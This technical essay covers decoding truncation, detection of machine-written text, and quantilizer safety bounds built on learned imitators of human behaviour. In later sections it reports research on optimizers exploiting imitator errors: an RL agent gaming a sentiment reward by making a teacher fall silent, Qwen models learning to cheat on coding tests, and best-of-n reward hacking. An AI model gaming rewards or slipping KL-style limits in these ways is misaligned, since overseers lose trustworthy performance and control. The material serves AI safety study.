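Most of the lost points came from incoherent text rather than wrong answers. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. La Rosa tested truncation rules on four of these models at temperature 1.3. Every rule improved accuracy on all four, and the best rule brought each model back to within six points of its score at 0.7.

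On the models that kept their accuracy, La Rosa made 96 comparisons between truncation and plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and the largest gain from truncation was 3.3 points. Each test had only 50 questions, however, so the data are compatible with a true gain of up to 9 points.

Further training after pretraining affects how fragile a model is. Hermes-3 lost half as many points as Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model but different further training. All 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so the study doesn't show whether a pure imitator needs truncation.

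Default temperatures are mostly in the range where La Rosa found little benefit. In July 2026, the default was 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The llama.cpp server also applies top-k at 40, nucleus sampling at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 by default, so someone who sets only the temperature is still truncating. People who run open models themselves can change or remove these rules, but if a model is available only through a company's API, the company decides which settings users can change.

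### How many samples a comparison needs

Part of the reason these disputes last is that small differences in accuracy are expensive to measure. If v is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between two samplers' scores, the usual formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ is

n ≈ 7.85 × v / δ²

This gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With v = 0.2, detecting a one-point difference (δ = 0.01) takes 15,700 questions, while GSM8K's test set has 1,319. Khanbayov and Kurban estimated that comparing real pairs of samplers takes about 14,700 to 23,700 questions when both are run once on the same questions.

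Their method reduces the requirement by pairing samplers so that they share tokens until they diverge. If the two never diverge on a question, they get the same score on it, so the question adds no noise. Pairing cut the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 in most of their tests. Answering each question several times also helps. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference between min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95 takes about 8 samples per question on GSM8K, 32 on the mathematics test MATH-500, and 210 on AIME 2025.

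AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a one-point difference is less than a third of a question. More samples average out the luck in each answer, but they can't show how the samplers would compare on other questions. If the samplers' relative performance varies from question to question as much as the data allow, no number of samples on these 30 questions would be enough to confirm a one-point difference. A one- or two-point lead reported for a new truncation rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is better, unless the study was very large.

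### The words that truncation removes

All these tests score what a sampler writes. The human texts that Garcés Arias and colleagues ran through five open models also show what it can no longer write. These are the average shares of human tokens that each rule would have excluded:

| Top-k setting | Human tokens excluded | Nucleus setting | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 49.5% | p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
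| k = 5 | 25.0% | p = 0.8 | 15.6% |
| k = 10 | 18.1% | p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| k = 50 | 8.1% | p = 0.95 | 3.9% |
| k = 100 | 5.6% | p = 0.99 | 0.8% |

Losing 8 percent of tokens affects far more than 8 percent of sentences. If exclusions were independent, which they may not be, only about one in eight human sentences of 25 tokens would survive, since 0.92²⁵ is about 0.12.

Cutting the tail mainly removes words that carry the meaning. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42 percent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12 percent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". Raising k to 50 lowered these figures to 24 and 3 percent, restoring most of the lost function words but less than half of the lost content words. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a model that can't produce its least likely tokens may become unable to discuss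 topics and names that are already rare.

Epsilon and eta sampling exclude tokens below a minimum probability. In all five models, each rule had a setting that excluded fewer human-written tokens than nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 while keeping a smaller set of tokens on average.

| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept | Average retained mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 | 0.92 |
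| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 | 0.96 |
| Epsilon, 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 | 0.96 |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 | 0.95 |
| Locally typical, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 | 0.92 |
| Locally typical, p = 0.2 | 54.9% | 8 | 0.46 |

(The nucleus figure at p = 0.9 differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate analysis.) Nucleus sampling at 0.95 and epsilon sampling at 0.0003 both retain about 0.96 and exclude nearly the same share of human tokens. But epsilon sampling keeps fewer than half as many tokens, so it probably admits fewer junk tokens.

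### Telling truncated text from human text

If truncation removes words that people use, its output should be recognisable. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated almost 1.9 million texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings. They trained simple classifiers on two features of each text: how predictable it was under another language model, and how varied its phrases were.

The classifiers scored about 0.97 on AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one (random guessing gives 0.5). Looser truncation made detection somewhat harder. Raising k from 1 to 15 lowered the AUC from 0.988 to 0.924, and raising p from 0.6 to 0.95 lowered it from 0.978 to 0.935. The classifiers scored above 0.98 on text from both GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which were run with their default settings.

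This experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from truncation, because the software's default settings may have truncated further than the rule under test. Garcés Arias and colleagues therefore ran a second test on two models, applying each rule on its own. For Qwen2-7B, text from rules that excluded fewer human tokens was always harder to detect, and the loosest epsilon setting lowered the AUC by about 0.14 compared with nucleus sampling. For GPT2-XL, text from some of the rules that excluded fewer human tokens was easier to detect. Truncation is therefore a plausible cause of detectability, but the evidence is mixed.

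Text that is hard to detect as machine-written isn't necessarily good. People rated the quality of 300 texts from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the classifier's output. With some settings, contrastive search, a method that penalises repetition, produced text that the classifiers could barely tell from human writing (an AUC of 0.53). Its texts averaged 2.3 for quality, compared with 3.3 for human ones. Incoherent text can have the same average predictability and variety as good prose.

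### Is truncated text closer to human text?

Cutting the tail improved the quality of GPT-2's text, and it does the same for any model whose output becomes incoherent at the chosen temperature. For other models, accuracy tests show no clear gain, but those tests don't measure how well a model writes stories or essays.

Cutting the tail reduces diversity, which can bring it closer to the human level or push it below. Pure sampling from GPT-2 Large produced texts that overlapped less than human ones do, partly because nonsense is varied. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 brought the overlap almost exactly to the human level, but top-k sampling with k = 40 raised it above that level.

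Matching D, the human distribution, is a stricter test. The forward KL divergence from D is infinite if a sampler gives zero probability to anything people write. Total variation distance stays finite, and truncation can lower or raise it. In the flat example from the previous section, suppose people use the 100 sound tokens equally often. The untruncated model puts 5 percent of its probability on junk, so its distance from D is 0.05. Min-p removes exactly the junk and brings the distance to zero. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 also removes the junk, but it drops five sound tokens, so the distance remains 0.05. Top-k with k = 3 raises it to 0.97.

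For real text, the exclusion rates give a minimum for this distance. If people choose excluded tokens 8 percent of the time, a sampler that never produces them is at least 0.08 away from D at an average step. Truncation at that setting improves the match only if the full learned distribution was more than 0.08 away from D, and nobody can directly check whether it was.

Over a whole passage, the truncated distribution's distance from D is at least the share of human passages that contain an excluded token. That share grows with passage length and may approach one. The full learned distribution may also be far from D over a long passage, but it can still produce every human passage.

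## How accurate must a learned distribution be for the quantilizer's bound to hold?

The quantilizer's safety bound holds for a learned distribution only if the model never makes a harmful action much more likely than it would be for people. If the model overstates probabilities by a factor of at most M, the bound becomes M times weaker. Maximum-likelihood training puts no useful limit on M, because a model can match people almost perfectly on average and still make a catastrophe thousands of times too likely.

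### Proving the bound

Suppose first that the quantilizer draws from the human distribution, D, and let Q(a) be the probability that it takes action a. Carey's lemma is that, for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The rule given earlier assigns probability D(a)/q to each action ranked above the cut-off and zero to each action ranked below it, so the upper bound of D(a)/q needs a proof only for the action that straddles the cut-off. That action gets the remaining probability. It and the actions above it have a total base probability of at least q, so their values of D(a)/q sum to at least one. The remaining probability therefore can't exceed D(a)/q for the straddling action.

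In the earlier example of the trader, plan 3 straddles the cut-off. It gets 0.5, and its cap is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75.

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action. Multiplying both sides of the lemma by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the bound:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

This step requires that no cost is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. It requires nothing else, so a single action can have an enormous cost as long as people take it rarely enough to keep their average cost low. If c(a) is 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others, the bound limits the probability of a catastrophe.

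### Why no other strategy guarantees more

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal in a particular sense, and Carey restates the theorem. Take any strategy, and let t be the largest factor by which it makes an action likelier than D does. Suppose all we know about the hidden cost is that its average over D is at most k. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on an action that the strategy makes t times likelier. The average cost over D is then k and the strategy's is t × k, so for a given k the worst case depends only on t.

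For a given t, a quantilizer with q = 1/t gets the most utility by raising the best actions to t times their base probability until no probability is left.

The trader could instead always follow plan 2, which avoids the crash. The trader would normally follow plan 2 about one time in ten, so this makes it ten times as likely. If plan 2 has some hidden cost, the expected cost could rise tenfold. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 limits the increase to a factor of five.

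A strategy that takes an action people never take has no guarantee, because people's record contains no information about that action's cost. Carey points out that this affects agents that maximise a weighted sum of utility and similarity to people, since such an agent settles on a single best action. If there is a continuum of possible actions, each has probability zero under D, and the hidden cost of the chosen one could be unlimited.

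The bound guarantees that a quantilizer's performance is at least its expected utility minus k/q. Lowering q from 1 (plain imitation) to 0.1 raises the worst-case hidden cost from k to 10k, so it improves the guarantee only if expected utility rises by more than 9k.

### When hidden effects can also be good

Carey extends the theory to cases in which an action can turn out better than the utility function indicates, as well as worse. True performance is the utility plus a hidden effect, and the average hidden effect of people's actions is no worse than −k. If no action has a hidden benefit greater than b, then

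performance ≥ expected utility − k/q − (1/q − 1) × b

The formula includes the last term because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in people's average. Suppose people choose two plans equally often, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful plan has the higher utility score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks it and loses 1,000, exactly the amount the formula allows. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

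The best strategy depends on which hidden effects are possible:

| Possible hidden effects | Best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, benefit at most b | Quantilizer | Its expected utility − k/q − (1/q − 1) × b |
| Harm at most h, unlimited benefit | Maximiser or imitator, whichever is higher | Highest utility − h, or people's average utility − k |
| Unlimited harm and benefit | Imitator | People's average utility − k |

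When harm is limited to h, a maximiser can't lose more than h. In an example where the best plan has a utility of 100, people average 10 and k is 2, the maximiser's guarantee is 50 when h is 50, and the imitator's is 8. When h is 95, the maximiser's guarantee is only 5, so imitation is better. A quantilizer's guarantee is never higher than the better of the two.

When harm and benefit are both unlimited, any departure from D can be disastrous. A strategy that differs from D must take some action more often than people do and another less often. The first could have a huge hidden harm and the second a huge hidden benefit, and these would cancel in people's average but not in the strategy's. This applies to a quantilizer with q = 0.99 and to an imitator that has learned D imperfectly.

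The theorem allows hidden costs of any size but requires hidden benefits to be limited. A comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from models trained on human text, mistakenly states that the guarantee relies on each action's hidden cost being bounded above.

How much this restriction matters depends on what one wants to bound. Total performance is hard to guarantee for an agent whose actions could have large unforeseen benefits. The probability of a catastrophe is easier to bound, because the cost then depends only on whether an action is a catastrophe, and other benefits can't make it negative.

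### Replacing people with a model

When the quantilizer draws from the learned distribution, P, the lemma limits Q(a) to P(a)/q. If the density ratio P(a)/D(a) never exceeds M, then

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q ≤ (M/q) × D(a)

and by the same steps as before,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (M/q) × people's expected cost

If M is 10, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has only the cost guarantee that q = 0.001 would give over the true distribution, without the extra utility that the lower q might bring. The utility gain needed to justify lowering q from 1 to 0.1 also rises from 9k to 90k.

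The bound weakens only if the learned model overestimates the probability of a catastrophe, because an underestimate lowers the cap on the quantilizer's chance of causing one.

Underestimating a good action's probability reduces performance. Suppose people follow an excellent, harmless plan one time in a hundred, and it ranks first. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 over D would always follow it. If the model gives the plan a probability of only one in a thousand, the quantilizer follows it one time in ten and follows lower-ranked plans the other 90 percent of the time. Some of those may be harmful plans that a quantilizer over D would have excluded, but the probability of following any one of them is still at most P(a)/q.

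An imperfect model must overestimate some probabilities. Its distribution P and the true distribution both sum to one, so if P is too low somewhere, it must be too high somewhere else. The only way to avoid this is to leave some probability unassigned, for example by letting the imitator decline to act.

A language model cannot meet the condition on M if it is taken literally. Softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, so M is infinite if there is even one sequence that people would never write. But most such sequences are harmless nonsense, and there are two ways to relax the condition.

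One way to relax the accuracy requirement is to compare groups of actions instead of individual ones. If C is the set of all catastrophic actions, the quantilizer's chance of causing a catastrophe is at most P(C)/q. Only the density ratio for C as a whole matters, so the model can be wrong about how probability is divided among the actions in C without weakening the bound.

The other is to allow a few exceptions. If actions with a density ratio above M have a total probability of ε under the model, then

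chance of a catastrophe ≤ (M/q) × D(C) + ε/q

The quantilizer can also multiply the probability of the exceptions by 1/q. With q = 0.01, keeping the last term below one in ten thousand requires ε below one in a million. In the earlier example, an off-support mass of 0.1 percent per token put at least one off-support token in 63 percent of 1,000-token texts. This version of the bound would be usable for such a model only if someone could show that nearly all of those texts were harmless.

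### The largest density ratio

Information theorists have a name for the quantity that the bound requires. The Rényi divergence of order α from P to D is

R_α(P‖D) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(a)^α D(a)^(1−α)

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) reviews the properties of Rényi divergence. At order 1, defined as a limit, the divergence equals the reverse KL, KL(P‖D). At infinite order, it equals log M, where M is the largest density ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so the reverse KL is at most log M, but it can be small even when M is large.

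A formula proved by Kurri, Kosut and Sankar (2022), in *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage*, shows why the quantilizer needs infinite order:

R_∞(P‖D) = the largest value of log (average of c over P / average of c over D)

Here c ranges over all non-negative functions, which include every cost function the standard bound allows. M is therefore the largest possible ratio of the model's expected cost to people's, if we know only that the cost is never negative. If we knew the cost function, we would need only the ratio for that function, which might be much smaller.

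Suppose an agent maximises its expected utility minus γ times its infinite-order divergence from the base distribution, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Its best strategy is a quantilizer. If the agent uses the order-1 divergence instead, its best strategy weights each action by its base probability times exp(utility/γ), a factor that has no cap. If an action has a base probability of one in a million and a utility 14γ higher than every other action's, its weight grows by a factor of 1.2 million relative to the others, and the agent takes it 55 percent of the time.

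Differential privacy requires the same kind of worst-case limit. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that an algorithm is differentially private if changing one entry in its dataset changes its output distribution by only a small infinite-order divergence. A privacy engineer can design an algorithm to meet this limit, for instance by adding random noise, but the designer of a quantilizer cannot control how people behave.

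Training an imitator minimises forward KL, which is an average over people's actions. The infinite-order divergence is a maximum over the model's actions, so an action that people almost never take can determine M while hardly affecting the training loss.

Training does provide a guarantee about D/P, though safety requires a limit on P/D. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, which means roughly that the model doesn't give far too little probability to what its training data contain. Coverage can also improve faster than the average loss. Good coverage helps a quantilizer's performance because good human actions remain available for it to select.

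### Plans with many steps

Density ratios multiply from token to token, so even a limit of M = 2 is strict for a long plan. A model reaches that limit on a 1,000-token plan if it overestimates each token's probability by an average of 0.07 percent.

The quantilizer's own factor of 1/q also multiplies across decisions. An agent that quantilizes three decisions separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times more likely than it is under the base distribution. With a learned distribution, the factor for n decisions can be as high as (M/q)ⁿ.

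If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, and earlier decisions don't affect later ones, the factor of M/q still applies to the total. The larger factor matters when harm comes from a combination of decisions. For example, a trader might place a series of orders that are each harmless but together crash the market. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps applies the factor of 1/q only once, but the model then has to be accurate about whole plans.

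### Why two small KL divergences are not enough

Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergences, unlike distances on a map, don't obey the triangle inequality. The quantilizer can therefore be close to the model, and the model close to people, without the quantilizer being close to people.

Their proposition concerns a trusted policy τ, a base policy β trained to imitate it, and a proposed policy π that must stay close to the base. For any ε above zero, however small, it is possible that

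KL(π‖β) ≤ ε and KL(τ‖β) ≤ ε, but KL(π‖τ) = ∞

The proof uses a case like the one described earlier, where an imitator sometimes does what people never do. Suppose the base and proposed policies are identical, and both take an action that the trusted policy never takes with probability ε/2. The first divergence is then zero and the second is below ε, but the third is infinite.

The largest density ratio does carry over in the required way:

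largest Q/D ≤ (largest Q/P) × (largest P/D)

The quantilizer limits Q/P to 1/q, and an accurate enough model would limit P/D to M, which together give the bound of M/q.

Total variation distance also obeys the triangle inequality, but Cohen and colleagues show that it is a poor constraint on an optimizer. Even if the base policy is perfect, an agent that maximizes utility within a fixed total variation distance of that policy increases the probability only of actions that are optimal under its utility function. If the allowed distance is 0.01, the agent could raise the probability of one disastrous action from zero to 1 percent.

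### What a small forward KL permits

The following example shows how unsafe a learned distribution can be even when it is accurate on average. The case is invented, and its figures are calculated from the formulas rather than measured in an experiment.

Take the earlier case in which people cause a catastrophe in one decision in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 over their true distribution causes it in at most one in ten thousand. Suppose the model's forward KL is 0.01 nats per whole action (a nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits). If d is the true probability of the catastrophe and p is the model's, then

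KL(D‖P) ≥ d log(d/p) + (1 − d) log((1 − d)/(1 − p))

This follows from the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for every order. Sorting actions into coarser categories, here "catastrophe" and "everything else", can never increase a divergence. The two sides are equal if the model gets the relative probabilities of all other actions right.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives p = 0.00996. The model can therefore make the catastrophe almost 10,000 times too likely while making every other action only 1 percent too rare. If the utility function ranks the catastrophe first, the quantilizer causes it with probability 0.00996/0.01, or 99.6 percent.

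Limiting one of the Rényi divergences from P to D to 0.01 nats would work better, and the limit is more protective at higher orders:

| Measure limited to 0.01 nats | Highest density ratio for the catastrophe | Quantilizer's highest chance of causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 9,960 | 99.6% |
| Reverse KL (order 1) | 1,570 | 16% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 101 | 1% |
| Rényi divergence of infinite order | 1.01 | 0.01% |

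In practice, the quantilizer might sample 100 answers and return the best one. This has the same cap as q = 0.01, because the chance that an action appears among 100 draws is at most 100 times its probability. If the model gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.00996, at least one of the 100 answers is catastrophic 63 percent of the time. That is below the cap of 99.6 percent, but still thousands of times more than the original bound allows.

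How small would the forward KL have to be to guarantee safety by itself? When the catastrophe is rare under both distributions, the smallest forward KL that permits a density ratio of M is about

d × (M − 1 − ln M)

If the model's forward KL is below this value, the density ratio must be below M. For the catastrophe that people cause once in a million decisions, the requirements are:

| Density ratio to guarantee | Forward KL must be below (nats per action) | Quantilizer's highest chance, q = 0.01 |
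|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0000003 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.0000067 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.000094 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00099 | 1 in 10 |

For a plan of 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a ratio of 2 requires an average forward KL of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. In the experiment by LeBrun and colleagues, more training data reduced GPT2-medium's loss by 0.16 nats per token. The forward KL before the improvement must therefore have been at least 0.16 nats per token, about 500 million times the requirement. Current models are far better than GPT2-medium, but no plausible improvement in average loss would be enough to meet the requirement.

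Nobody could confirm such a small value either. A model's log loss is its forward KL plus the entropy of human behavior, which is unknown. Even if the entropy were known exactly, the loss varies between actions. With a standard deviation of only 1 nat per action, measuring the average loss to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ nats would take about ten trillion test actions. Counting catastrophes directly would take only a few million samples from the model, but someone would have to recognise each catastrophe.

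Averaging also hides errors in unusual situations. Suppose one decision in a hundred involves a market panic, and the model is perfect the rest of the time. An average forward KL of 0.01 nats then allows 1 nat during panics, so the model could give a catastrophe a 63 percent probability in a panic even if people almost never cause one then.

### How likely is the worst case?

These figures are worst cases that are possible under a small forward KL, not predictions of how a real model would behave. The worst case requires the model to put all of its misplaced probability on the catastrophe, and the utility function to rank the catastrophe first. If the model spread 1 percent of its probability evenly over 10,000 kinds of action that people rarely or never take, including the catastrophe, the catastrophe's probability would rise by only one in a million. Its density ratio would be 2, and the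 quantilizer's chance of causing it would be at most one in 5,000.

The errors measured in small language models give some reason to expect better than the worst case. Those models overestimated the probability of garbled sentences and underestimated that of rare, well-formed ones. If a catastrophic plan has to be coherent to work, a model with similar errors might give it too little probability, which wouldn't weaken the bound. But the measurements were of sentences, and nobody has established that a model's errors about harmful actions follow the same pattern.

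*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the worry that as q falls, the quantilizer selects answers that are less typical of the model, and some may not be humanlike at all. The post's example is a model that plays the part of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. An answer given in that role could be coherent, rank highly and have a very large density ratio.

The human rate is uncertain too. A clean record of a million decisions is compatible with a rate of three in a million. For q = 0.01 and a density ratio of at most 2, that rate would raise the bound from two to six in ten thousand.

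A large density ratio isn't always dangerous. If people cause a catastrophe once in a billion decisions and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the density ratio is 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in ten thousand decisions, because its probability of taking an action a is at most P(a)/q. The density ratio matters when people's safety record is the only evidence that the catastrophe is rare, because we can then conclude only that the model's probability is at most M times people's.

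## What happens when an optimizer searches the tail of an imitator?

An imitator's rare errors do little damage under random sampling, because they stay rare. An optimizer that selects samples by score, or trains the model towards a high score, can make some of those errors common. Cohen and colleagues proved that an optimizer can find such errors even in an ideal imitator, and they observed a mild version of the problem in a real language model. The risk to a quantilizer depends largely on how strictly it selects.

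### How selection changes which errors matter

Suppose an imitator of the trader makes two kinds of error, each in one plan in a thousand. Some plans are gibberish, and others report profits that don't exist. A quantilizer that ranks plans by reported profit puts the gibberish at the bottom and the plans with fictitious profits at the top.

| | Chance of gibberish | Chance of fictitious profits |
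|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 0 | 100% |

The utility function therefore filters out some of the nonsense that truncation would remove, because that nonsense scores badly. The errors that remain are the ones that score well. Log loss doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how the utility function would score an error.

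The same thing happens in best-of-n sampling, where a program draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect score inevitably makes true performance worse. It also introduces a method for choosing how hard to select, which clearly beat ordinary best-of-n sampling in its experiments. But the method requires some measure of true performance, and a quantilizer is meant to guard against harms that nobody has measured.

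Reinforcement learning can search further than drawing a fixed batch of samples can. It makes high-scoring behavior a little more likely after each batch, so the next batch contains more of it. To keep the agent close to the imitator, developers often limit or penalize KL(π‖P), where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions).

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. However, limiting an agent's KL divergence restricts it much less than making it a quantilizer with the same maximum divergence. Under a limit of 10 nats, an agent can take an action about half the time even if the imitator gives that action a probability of one in two billion. A quantilizer with a maximum divergence of 10 nats has a q of about 1 in 22,000, and would take that action at most once in about 90,000 decisions.

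### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues studied a theoretically ideal imitator that predicts people's actions by Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could predict those actions and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. As it watches people act, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and it predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Nobody can run it exactly, because that would take unlimited computation.

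An agent then chooses actions to maximise a utility function, U, within a limit on its total KL divergence from this imitator. Theorem 1 concerns what happens after an unprecedented event, E, such as a share index closing above a million for the first time. For any target v below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy exceeds v, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most

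Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The search for a good policy needs the product v × ξ as an input. The constant d, which Cohen and colleagues describe as small, covers the code for the search. The limit does not depend on the length of the agent's life or the safety of the people it imitates.

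The proof pairs every program with a modified copy that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that people will pursue U almost perfectly. The copy needs at most Δ extra bits of code to recognise E, compute U and find the policy, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Nothing people do before E can change this ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until then.

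When E happens, the twins together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ bits, however long the sequence is, and so the KL divergence is also at most Δ. If Δ is 100 bits, an agent can pursue U for a million steps with an average KL divergence of at most 0.0001 bits per step.

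More training data hardly helps, since it affects the limit mainly by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that reaching a given time step is always unprecedented, and that some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions. An agent that needn't act urgently can imitate people until a suitable event occurs, and imitating them uses none of its KL budget.

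The theorem is less worrying for a quantilizer than it first appears. If people would never follow the near-optimal policy, the imitator's density ratio for that policy is infinite, which violates the strict form of the accuracy condition. But the imitator may still give the policy a tiny probability. When Δ is 100 bits, the theorem guarantees a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would multiply the policy's probability by at most 100. The true probability could be higher, since the theorem gives only a lower bound, but the theorem applies most directly to an agent whose KL budget is larger than Δ.

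The argument also assumes that U leaves out something important, that near-optimal utility is therefore dangerous, and that the agent is capable enough to find the policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but they argue that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about machine-learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. A real network may give the dangerous policy much more or much less probability than the theorem's lower bound.

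Readers on LessWrong questioned the emphasis on imitation in the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues. One commenter argued that if an agent can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behavior to it too. Another replied that rewards can be extrapolated further than behavior, since a person might reward a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps they would never have thought of. The theorem assumes something like the second view, because U is a fixed program that can score any history, while the imitator has to infer what people would do.

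### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's replies and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. After each reply, a classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter exchanges left room for more rewards.

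The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, measured from Mixtral's predictions of what the teacher would write. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it well, so they designed the agent's network to stay within the budget.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and many of these empty exchanges fit into one conversation. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which drew on the budget only once and made room for more exchanges.

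With 10 nats, it couldn't make the change of spacing or force every reply to be empty, but it used almost all 10 to move towards the same pattern. This resembles the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found, in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. It also resembles the proof, where the policy uses nats once to switch to a simple behavior and then needs almost no more to continue it.

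Cohen and colleagues doubled the length to 512 tokens but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average budget per token. Yet silence remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. They advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
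|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. Mixtral | 11% v. 89% | 4% v. 96% |
| 10-nat agent v. Mixtral | 15% v. 85% | 29% v. 71% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 18% v. 82% | 14% v. 86% |

The agent may have exploited either an error in Mixtral or something that people really write. A policy that always follows one pattern can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if that model gives the pattern a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that Mixtral makes silence more likely than it is in the training data. But they are guessing about the data, and text from the web may well include blank templates and broken transcripts.

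Suppose silence does have a probability of 1 in 22,000 and gets the highest total reward. A program that picked the best of 22,000 conversations would pick a silent one 63 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose silence in at most 0.5 percent of conversations, so moderate selection would have mostly avoided this failure.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the dangerous policy is simple because a short program can find it by maximising U. In the experiment, silence is simple for a different reason and happens to earn a high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify this step of the theory, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic. They also tested only one task, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

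Another LessWrong commenter compared the result to adversarial images, which look normal to people but contain small changes that an optimizer has chosen to fool a classifier. The commenter suggested checking not only whether each token looks normal, but also whether a summary of the whole text does. A summary of the silent lesson would look very odd.

More recent models also learn to exploit faulty rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on example solutions and then applied reinforcement learning in a test environment built to study cheating. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3 percent before this training to 38 percent after both stages. The rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. These rates show how far training can amplify an uncommon behavior,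 but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already trained to follow instructions, so it wasn't a pure imitator.

### Carey's three games

Carey's experiments are a more direct test of quantilizers built from learned imitators. In each game, the agents received a score that differed from the true objective:

| Game | Human recordings | Score given to the agents | True objective | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
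| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". It outperformed the maximisers in all three games, but beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01.

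Carey's paper is inconsistent about which values of q the experiments used. The methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, while the results caption lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, since the discussion of Hopper also refers to q = 0.01.

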